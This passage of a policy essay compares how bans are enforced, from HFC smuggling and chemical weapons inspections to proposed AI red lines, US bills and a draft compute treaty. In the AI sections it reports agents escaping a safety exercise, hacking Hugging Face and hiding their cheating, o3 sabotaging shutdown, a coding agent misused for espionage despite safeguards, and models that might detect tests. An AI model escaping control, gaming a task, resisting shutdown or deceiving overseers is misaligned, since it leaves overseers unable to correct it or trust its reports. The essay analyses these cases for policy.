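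Air monitoring helps less here, because a smuggled HFC is the same molecule as a legal one. Governments also argue about the mismatch between reported and measured HFC emissions, which Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) describes as one of the more contentious issues at that year's Montreal Protocol meeting.

The EU's 2024 law on these gases links customs checks to the quota register and sets a stronger penalty. Each country's maximum fine for illegal trade must be at least five times the market value of the gas. Suppose a smuggler gets the gas for nothing and a court imposes a fine of exactly five times its value. If the chance of getting caught is p, the smuggler's expected gain, as a multiple of the gas's value, is

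(1 − p) − 5p = 1 − 6p

Smuggling then becomes unprofitable once officials catch more than one consignment in six. If the fine only equalled the value of the gas, they would have to catch half. Higher fines can therefore make up for some missed shipments, but only if the smuggler can pay them.

### Banned chemicals in consumer products

EU inspectors find banned or restricted chemicals in many ordinary products. In 2022, authorities in 26 European countries checked more than 2,400 items in a project coordinated by the European Chemicals Agency. Overall, 18% broke EU chemicals law, but the rate varied widely:

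| Products | Share that broke the law |
|---|---|
| Electrical goods such as chargers, cables and electrical toys | 52% |
| Sports equipment | 18% |
| Other toys | 16% |
| Clothing and fashion accessories | 15% |

In an earlier project on online sales, inspectors checked products against chemical restrictions, and more than three-quarters failed. A 2024 check of about 4,500 cosmetics found banned ingredients in 6%. Cosmetics have to list their ingredients, so inspectors could find banned ones by reading the label, and manufacturers had little hope of hiding them. Finding lead in the solder of a phone charger, however, takes a laboratory test.

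Inspectors often choose the kinds of products they suspect, so these are not the rates for all products on sale. But they show that a banned substance can still be in shops years after the ban takes effect. A regulator that wants the true rate should also test some products at random.

### Chemical weapons inspections and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention has some of the strongest inspection powers of any treaty. Its inspectors visit more than 200 industrial sites in a normal year. Any member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another member, which may not refuse. No member used this power in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because governments feared retaliation, or embarrassment if the inspectors found nothing.

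Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, and international teams removed and destroyed them. Inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. Syrian forces also dropped chlorine, which they could obtain legally.

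A joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons blamed the Syrian government for the 2017 attack on Khan Shaykhun, and Russia then vetoed an extension of the team's mandate. In 2018 the treaty's members gave the Organisation its own power to name attackers. They didn't suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021, by which time the penalty was close to symbolic.

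Inspections still destroyed a large stockpile that Syria could otherwise have used, but they missed some of what it had hidden, and the Security Council failed to punish the attacks. Inspectors are good at checking what a country declares, but often need a tip to find anything else. *Governing dual-use technologies* describes a similar case in Iran, where an opposition group revealed the secret nuclear programme in 2002 and international inspectors later confirmed the breach. Their agency could only report Iran to the Security Council, which did impose sanctions.

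### Few AI bans say who will notice a breach

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) is the best survey of how governments plan to detect breaches of AI bans. Between June and July 2026, five researchers searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of the EU and 19 countries and territories. They left out the United States and China, where most frontier developers are. They looked for rules that apply to general-purpose AI or to harms associated with it, and recorded what each rule requires, whom it applies to, and its legal force.

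Of the 127 prohibitions found, 90 target a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use bans are legally binding, compared with a fifth of the capability bans. None of the 127 sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect.

Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% include no method for detecting a breach. Among the rest, more than half rely on the company or other regulated body to monitor itself, 30% do not specify who monitors, and 14%, or about eight prohibitions, assign the task to an independent monitor.

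Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 name no means of detecting breaches, a higher share than average. Schwab and colleagues attribute this to where the bans appear. Absolute bans tend to be in criminal laws and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or damage to a company's reputation. Conditional bans tend to be in regulatory systems that already have supervisors, reports and inspections to check compliance.

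This explanation is convincing, but breaches of a law may still be detected even if the law doesn't specify who will detect them. Theft laws don't, for example, because victims can notice and report missing property. Complaints can also reveal visible uses of AI, such as fake nude images, but not a model's hidden ability to help design a virus. The omission therefore matters most for the 24 capability bans, only two-fifths of which name any means of detection.

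The prohibitions also cover few of the most severe dangers. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. Several address loss of control, but in very different terms. For example, under Emirati ethics principles AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people, while an Indian guideline requires human approval for critical actions. Schwab and colleagues conclude that negotiators of an international agreement on red lines would find little national practice to build on.

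That conclusion is probably a little too pessimistic, because the survey excludes defence and national security rules, along with most general laws that do not mention AI. A country that criminalises developing biological weapons has already banned doing so with AI, even if the survey does not count that law.

The study has other limits. It records what is written in the documents, not whether anyone enforces it. The team chose the 20 jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages do not represent the world as a whole. The counts combine binding laws with guidance and unpassed bills, and one long document can contribute many entries. The categories draw partly on EU law, which makes the EU's rules look more complete. One of the paper's authors works at The Future Society, which helps lead the campaign for red lines. These limits do not make the basic finding about missing detectors less believable,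 since anyone can check it against the texts.

### Enforcing the EU AI Act's bans

The first eight bans in the EU's AI Act took effect in February 2025, but the rules on fines and national authorities did not apply until 2 August 2025. Each member country must appoint at least one market surveillance authority, the kind of body that also checks whether toys and machines are safe. These authorities can demand documents, investigate complaints from anyone and order a company to withdraw a system. Each year they must report any banned practices they have found to the Commission.

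Many countries missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing authorities, and by the start of 2026 none had announced a fine for a banned practice. The lack of fines is weak evidence about whether companies were obeying, because new regulators need time to hire staff and build cases. The ban on sexual imagery is too new to have an enforcement record.

Regulators have used older laws in the meantime. After the Grok scandal, the Commission opened an investigation into X in January 2026 under its law on online platforms. Before the AI Act banned face scraping, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands had already acted against it, fining the American company Clearview AI a total of about €90 million between 2022 and 2024. The Dutch authority complained that earlier fines had not changed the company's behaviour, and looked into holding its directors personally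 liable. A larger fine under the AI Act would not help much against a company with no assets in Europe.

The maximum fine can also be too low to deter small companies. It cannot exceed 7% of their turnover, so a company with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €140,000. If it made €500,000 in profit from a banned app, it would still be €360,000 better off after paying. Authorities should therefore quickly order such products off the market and ask app stores and payment companies to stop serving them.

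### What could do the job of air monitoring for AI

Watching data centres is probably the nearest equivalent to measuring a substance from a distant station, because a trained model releases nothing that spreads around the world. The data centres that train frontier models are large and use a lot of electricity, so satellites and power records can reveal them without the owner's help. The United States and Russia monitored each other's nuclear forces by satellite under their arms treaties, and agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites. But satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is training a banned model or serving an ordinary chatbot.

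Regulators would have to combine this with other sources:

| Source | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute records | Very large training runs and missing chips | Small models, retraining, and the purpose of a run |
| Tests by outside bodies | Dangerous abilities in a model they can access | Secret models, hidden abilities and later changes |
| Incident reports | Failures and harm that someone links to AI | Harm nobody traces to AI, and incidents a company conceals |
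| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false reports | Small, loyal groups and people working alone |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which has a co-author from the campaign group PauseAI, proposes a worldwide register that would track each advanced chip from the factory to its owner. Sellers would check buyers' identities, and inspectors could verify the chips' location after the sale. Like China's monitoring of carbon tetrachloride, the register would track something that every large producer needs and only a few suppliers handle. It would also give inspectors a second set of records to compare with a developer's own. The paper also proposes chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed, but says this hardware is not ready.

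Outside tests can measure capabilities more directly. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test frontier models before release, and METR has a contract to help the EU's AI Office assess loss-of-control risks. But developers give access voluntarily, and Schwab and colleagues cite evaluators who say that access is inconsistent and that they get days rather than weeks to test. Of the 136 rules on testing in the survey, 90 involve self-assessment and only 30 allow for an independent tester. Of the 11 jurisdictions with a public body that tests models, only the EU has one with the power to act on what it finds.

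An inspector can buy a sample of a product already on sale, as the investigators did in China. Anyone with an account can check whether an image generator refuses to undress a consenting volunteer in a photograph. Regulators should run such checks regularly, without telling the company which account is theirs.

Incident reports are useful only if companies have to make them. Schwab and colleagues found 27 rules on reporting serious AI incidents, only three of which set both a deadline and a penalty. Two of these are in EU law and the third covers Brazil's courts. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions had no reporting rule of their own. Schwab and colleagues defined an incident as involving actual harm, so they did not count duties to report near misses. Near misses may be the most valuable reports for a dangerous capability, because by the time there is harm it may be too late. In ten test runs, the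 UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people, and it published them without waiting for serious harm to occur.

Whistleblowers are probably the best way to learn about a secret project inside a company. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. Paying whistleblowers, as China's hotline does, could help, since an employee who reports a frontier developer may be giving up a very high salary. Rewards can also attract false accusations, so investigators would need access to the company's records to check each claim.

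### When model weights are public

All of these methods work best while a model is on its developer's computers. Once someone publishes the weights, outside testers can examine the model more freely, but they cannot find out who has copied it. A copy can run on too few chips to show up in a register of large data centres. The developer can no longer see what users ask, so it cannot report misuse. A person working alone also has no colleagues who could blow the whistle.

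The illegal CFC-11 left a similar problem in building foam, where it will leak out for decades. But the amount in the foam falls as it leaks, while people can keep copying a model. Regulators can still punish whoever published the weights and look for particular harmful uses, such as fake nude images on a website, but they cannot confirm that every copy of a dangerous model is gone. A ban on a capability therefore has to include checks before the weights leave the developer.

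## The method applied to four AI capabilities and uses

Campaigners have proposed red lines for help with biological weapons, for AI systems that carry out cyberattacks on their own, for political manipulation and for superintelligence, which usually means AI that exceeds human ability at almost all intellectual work. A ban suits some of these much better than others. The table gives short answers to the main questions as of December 2026.

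| Question | Help with biological weapons | Autonomous cyberattack | Covert political persuasion | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How bad is the harm? | Possibly millions of deaths, irreversible | Large losses, mostly repairable | Small shifts in opinion, usually reversible | Possibly human extinction |
| How good are tests and safeguards? | Tests are poor on practical work, and filters sometimes fail | Simulations are realistic, but filters sometimes fail | Experiments can measure the effect | Nobody can predict a system's abilities before training it |
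| Is the definition clear? | Partly | Partly, since defenders use the same skills | Yes, if it covers only hidden instructions | No |
| What could people use instead? | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, human hackers | Human propagandists, open persuasion | Weaker models, foreign developers |
| How many suppliers are there? | Few, until someone publishes the weights | Few, until someone publishes the weights | Anyone who runs a chatbot | A few companies that depend on a few chipmakers |
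| Who could notice a breach? | The developer and its testers | Victims and developers | Researchers with ordinary accounts | Governments that watch data centres |
| What would a ban lose? | Little, if vetted researchers keep access | A great deal | Almost nothing | Possibly a great deal |

### Substantial help with biological weapons

A pandemic could kill millions of people, and nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading. A ban would also hinder legitimate users less than it first appears, because very few of them need the dangerous help. A medical student or a crop scientist can work with a filtered model. The vaccine researchers who need more are a small group that a developer can vet, as Anthropic now does through its biomedical programme.

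How much a model adds to the danger is much less certain. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues found no agreed tests for some of the later stages of making a weapon. Safeguards are also imperfect, and in November Anthropic held back new models because its filters against misuse were not good enough.

Suppose giving the public an unfiltered model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by 0.1 percentage points. That adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. If the true increase were a hundred times smaller, the model would still add 10 expected deaths a year, while most users would gain almost nothing from the missing filters. A regulator can therefore forbid unfiltered release based on a rough estimate, but it needs a better one to forbid release with good filters, because that ban would deprive the public of a useful model.

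The better-supported choice is a ban with an exemption for developers who prove that their safeguards work. The law would forbid anyone to publish the weights of a model that gives this help. It would also forbid offering the model as a service until outside testers had confirmed that the safeguards work. A limited number of vetted researchers would keep access.

Controlled trials could overturn this choice. Researchers could give people with little training a harmless laboratory task and let half of them use the model. If the half with the model did no better than the others, the model's help would not be substantial and ordinary tiers would be enough. The ban would also achieve little if a model that anyone can download already gave the same help.

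### Autonomous cyberattack

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The oldest had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, add that, according to independent reviewers, people had checked only about 198 of the flaws by hand. A list of such flaws would be useful both to criminals and to the people who maintain the software.

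In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for espionage despite its safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the agent did 80 to 90% of the work in a campaign against about 30 targets, and about four break-ins succeeded. This was a serious failure, but Anthropic could see the campaign on its own systems and tell the public about it. It could not have done so if the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers. A ban on hosted models would push attackers towards models that nobody monitors.

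Sometimes there is no human attacker. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, a break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. The agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. Identity checks on customers would not have prevented this, because no customer was involved.

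Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against a model that might cause a catastrophe (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, 2026). Such an order would work on a developer's own servers but not on a copy of the model running elsewhere.

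Risk tiers suit this capability better than a ban, because most of the damage is repairable and defenders need the same skills as attackers. Developers should have to isolate their tests properly, vet the users who get the strongest tools and keep a working shutdown mechanism. A ban makes sense only for products designed and sold for breaking into other people's systems.

This choice depends on defenders repairing software before attackers get a comparable model. Suppose that takes attackers nine months. If defenders fix 30% of the remaining serious flaws each month, only about 4% will be left by then. If they fix 10% a month, 39% will be left. Evidence that grid operators and hospitals repair their systems at the slower rate would justify a temporary ban on general release, while vetted defenders used the model to catch up on repairs.

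### Covert political persuasion

A company or government could instruct a popular chatbot to push its users towards a political view without telling them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

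Part of the gap may be due to people hearing less argument from the covert chatbot, which could argue its side only when the topic came up, while the open one could spend the whole conversation on it. A chatbot that kept steering people towards politics might have more effect, but users would also be more likely to notice. People may be easier to influence on a candidate they know little about than on an economic policy.

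A small effect could still matter if one chatbot reached enough people. Suppose half of a country's voters used it and 1% of those users switched from one candidate to the other. The gap between the candidates would change by 1 percentage point, which could decide a very close election. But a vote is probably harder to change than an opinion on one policy.

The measured harm is therefore a fairly weak reason for a ban. A better reason is that a ban on hidden persuasion would prevent almost nothing of value, since anyone who wants to persuade people could still do so openly. Hidden persuasion also denies users the chance to decide whether to hear the argument. Like the EU's ban on sexual imagery, a ban could rest on people's rights and would not need proof of a large effect. The EU's existing ban on manipulative AI applies only where significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely, which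 would be hard to prove for a 1-point change.

The definition should cover knowingly setting up a chatbot to change users' political opinions without telling them, but not a political slant that a model picks up by accident in training. Researchers could look for breaches by asking the same questions from many accounts, and investigators could then demand the chatbot's instructions and training records.

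Banning persuasive ability would be a mistake, because a chatbot that is good at changing minds can also help someone stop smoking. Open political persuasion needs some management, especially since it had the larger effect in the experiment. Chatbots that do it should disclose who is paying and what they are trying to achieve.

The better-supported choice is to ban the covert practice and require disclosure for the open one. If investigators could not tell hidden instructions from accidental bias, the ban would punish innocent developers and miss guilty ones, and regular outside audits of political bias would be the better policy.

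### Superintelligence

People who want to ban superintelligence fear that it would kill everyone or take power permanently, so nobody could correct the mistake. Others expect it to bring enormous benefits in medicine and science. No existing test could settle the disagreement before someone builds such a system.

AI is already speeding up its own development. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, as reported in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

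Models also sometimes resist control. Dodge and Hochberg describe a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 model to let itself be shut down. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, and in 79 of 100 when it wasn't given that instruction. The test was artificial and o3 is now an old model, so this is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do. But the Hugging Face break-in shows that developers still can't guarantee control of the systems they have.

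Waiting also does harm, because people will die of diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured. Suppose a five-year delay reduced the chance of extinction from 5% to 3%, AI's benefits were the same every year, and nothing else counted. The delay would then be worthwhile if those benefits would otherwise last more than about 240 years. The choice therefore depends partly on how much weight people give to future generations. Counting everything else that extinction would destroy strengthens the case for delay.

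A ban in one country would do much less. If American developers created 70% of the risk and a US ban moved half of that abroad, 65% of the original risk would remain.

The better-supported choice is therefore an international ban on training runs above a set amount of computing, which would last until the participating governments voted to relax it. Until such a ban is agreed, each government should require developers to report how far they have automated their research, and should have the power to stop a dangerous training run.

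Strong evidence that developers could control such a system would reverse this choice. To provide it, they would have to predict how each more capable model will behave before training it, let outsiders check the predictions, and be right for several generations in a row. The ban would also become unworkable if people learned to train dangerous models on a handful of chips, because inspectors could not find all the chips.

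### Three American proposals

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers. The *AI Threat Prevention Act* followed on 4 December from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology.

| | Sanders–Casar bill | AI Threat Prevention Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
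|---|---|---|---|
| Main approach | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on other advanced AI until federal rules are ready | Independent safety tests before use, and a ban on the most dangerous systems | Outside evaluation, and court orders in emergencies |
| Help with biological weapons | Bans any system with this ability | Requires tests, with a ban for the worst systems | A judge can suspend a model if the threat is imminent |
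| Cyberattack | Bans systems that can get around restrictions to hack computers | Requires tests, with a ban for the worst systems | A judge can suspend a model if the threat is imminent |
| Covert persuasion | May be covered by the ban on systems that can deceive people | Not among the dangers in the institute's summary | Not a ground for suspension |
| Superintelligence | Bans it permanently | Requires tests of systems that evade human control, with a ban for the worst | A judge can suspend a model if its escape from control is an imminent threat |

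### The Sanders–Casar bill

The definition of superintelligence changed while the bill was being prepared. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published in early September, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That might well have covered the best models already on sale. The introduced text is narrower and requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A court would still need to know which tasks count, and whether to compare the system with an average adult or an expert.

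A second definition covers any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. No prosecutor could test whether a particular model meets this definition, which is the problem the lawyer on LessWrong identified.

The bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" characteristics, which it defines as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists a system's ability to give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Another is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors' first announcement, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, also mentioned systems that can subvert shutdown commands.

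Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the ban would outlaw today's leading models. In a September press release, the sponsors described current models as able to hack into computers and automate research. Reason is largely right about the wording. A chatbot that can bluff in poker can deceive humans, and the ban covers anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys such a system, even internally.

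Supporters could reply that catching today's models is part of the purpose, because if AI is already accelerating its own development, a law that applied only to superintelligence would come too late. That argument supports restricting automated research, but not banning every model that can deceive someone. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Such a bill would work better if it banned a practice that inspectors could look for, such as training a frontier model whose design no named person has approved.

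Defenders would also lose tools under the precursor ban. A hospital's security team could not lawfully keep a model that can hack computers, even to find weaknesses in the hospital's own systems. Domestic criminals would lose lawful access too, but foreign attackers would not. An exemption for licensed defenders would address most of this objection.

The pause covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same threshold the EU uses, so it would affect many models well behind the frontier. Casar stresses that it would not stop all AI development. It would begin immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before deploying it.

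These conditions measure whether the government is ready, not whether AI is safe. People could lengthen the pause by delaying the department's appointments or shorten it by rushing out weak rules. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after Congress created it in 2002, but it mostly combined existing agencies. A new AI department would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

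Individuals who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the prison terms for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which would presumably mean forced dissolution. These penalties would deter a wealthy developer much more than a fine would, but they would also frighten ordinary researchers if the law did not make clear which systems it covers.

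*Reason* also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations. This part of the bill is easier to defend, because a developer who causes a catastrophe will probably not have intended one, so a law that required intent would not cover the danger that most worries the bill's sponsors. But punishing recklessness is fair only if people can tell in advance what they must not build.

Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the then Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

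### Tests and emergency powers

For biological weapons, the AI Threat Prevention Act comes closest to the better-supported choice, because it combines a ban on the worst systems with tests for the rest. The Future of Life Institute points out that no federal law requires a risk evaluation before release. Its proposal would require independent tests both before anyone uses a system and before it is deployed. The earlier tests matter because a model can do damage inside the company that built it.

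The institute's short summary does not define "the most dangerous" systems, so much depends on how the law defines them. If the definition relied on test results, a model that detected the test could be misclassified. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes a 2025 paper by Ho and two colleagues, which concluded that "pre-deployment testing alone cannot identify all AI risks". Ho also recommended reports of harm after release, so that the government can respond to what tests miss.

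Anthropic's draft bill has the narrowest grounds for stopping a model. The threat must be imminent, and must involve more than $1 billion in damage or death or severe injury to more than 50 people. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) describes the procedure:

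1. An evaluator from a Commerce Department register assesses the developer. The developer may pay for this, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent threat, it must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
3. The department can then ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend the model.

No other department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. This would probably prevent a repeat of the June 2026 letter that took Claude Fable 5 off the market, since officials would have to show a judge their evidence. That is an improvement, and it would also protect Anthropic's smaller competitors.

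The word "imminent" is the main problem. If a model creates a 2% chance over the next year of an attack that kills a million people, the expected loss is 20,000 lives, but the developer's lawyers could argue that nothing is imminent. By the time an attack was close, someone might already have published the weights. The law should let a judge consider the probability and size of the harm together, with a lower threshold for acting against releases that nobody can reverse.

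The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so Illinois's compulsory audits, due to begin in 2028, might never happen. Anthropic has an interest in the law as one of the companies it would regulate. But according to *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026), the company has asked for some government power to block models since at least June, when it also proposed fines tied to global revenue.

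The draft's limits look strict compared with other proposals in Congress. The News International reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt deployment of dangerous models.

### If rivals do not comply

Opponents of a ban often argue that America would obey it and China would not. Dodge and Hochberg think China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They argue that American courts enforce treaties, while the Chinese Communist Party can prevent their enforcement in China. China is also behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up.

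They consider verification almost impossible, because one model can switch between legal work, scam emails and biology within a day, and an inspector would see no difference. They also point to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared nuclear technology for civilian purposes. Some of the technology it shared and the people it trained later ended up in weapons programmes.

Dodge and Hochberg's argument about use is a strong reason not to rely on a treaty against AI cyberattacks, but it is much weaker for large training runs. They themselves name chipmaking tools, advanced packaging and electricity as chokepoints in AI development. Inspectors can count or measure these because they are physical, and either only a few suppliers control them or large data centres need them in quantity.

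The argument about China's advantage also depends on verification. A freeze would keep China behind if inspectors could confirm that both countries had stopped, but otherwise China might well use the treaty to catch up. Research on verification would therefore do more to settle this dispute than further argument about China's intentions.

President Trump raised a simpler objection at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, when he said "Whoever wins superintelligence wins" and added that the United States was well ahead of China. His claim about winning would be true only if the winner could control the superintelligence it built. If nobody can, a faster race mainly brings the disaster sooner.

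Sanders answers concerns about China by noting that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. His bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on an international ban, but the American pause would begin without waiting for China to join. Roll Call reports that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory pause without an international agreement. While American companies lead by several months, a short pause might be acceptable, but a long one would probably lose them that lead.

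Other countries may be willing to act too. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a British bill seeks a ban. But Britain joining would do little to reassure anyone worried about China.

### A draft treaty that counts chips

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offer a detailed reply to these objections in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can test for that, the treaty relies on limits for training:

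| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval or oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Report it in advance, with all the training code, and accept monitoring |
| Above 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Forbidden |

The treaty presumes that a developer who breaks these limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so a prosecutor would not have to prove what the finished model could do. The agency would have 30 days to review a proposed run in the middle range and could extend that period. It could also pause a run that produced worrying behaviour.

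The treaty would also control the hardware. Within 120 days, every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are common AI chips, would have to be in a declared building that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24, so a cheat would need either far more chips or a long time.

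Countries that did not join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them, similar to the Montreal Protocol's trade limits. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is in an awkward diplomatic position, but it already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The treaty would let defenders and researchers keep existing AI. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody can recall models whose weights are already public, so the treaty restricts further training. Two-thirds of the agency's council could also approve larger training runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests.

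The limit of 10^24 operations would still stop a great deal of ordinary work, including the training of new models no more dangerous than those people already use. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already exceeded this limit, which is a tenth of the Sanders–Casar threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares chose a low limit because they expect training methods to improve, which would make models trained under the limit more capable.

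The treaty tries to slow this improvement by restricting research, but research is harder to inspect than chips, and the restrictions would limit scientists' freedom to publish. The agency's director could also lower the training limits immediately, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is a sensible way to handle fast-moving technology if governments are willing to give one official so much power.

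Enforcement is the most dangerous part. Yudkowsky and Soares want chips concentrated in known places partly so that other countries could destroy them if a member kept breaking the rules. They consider one country building superintelligence comparable to a mass nuclear attack. Governments that share this view might accept the risk of war, but those that doubt the danger would be threatening to bomb a nuclear power's data centres over it.

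The inspection rules may also be too weak for such a strict treaty. The draft treaty borrows its agency's structure and challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but makes the inspections easier to block. Under the Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Under the draft, a majority of the 15-member council would have to approve it first, so a suspected violator would need only enough allies to prevent a majority. Keeping the Convention's rule would make secret training much riskier.
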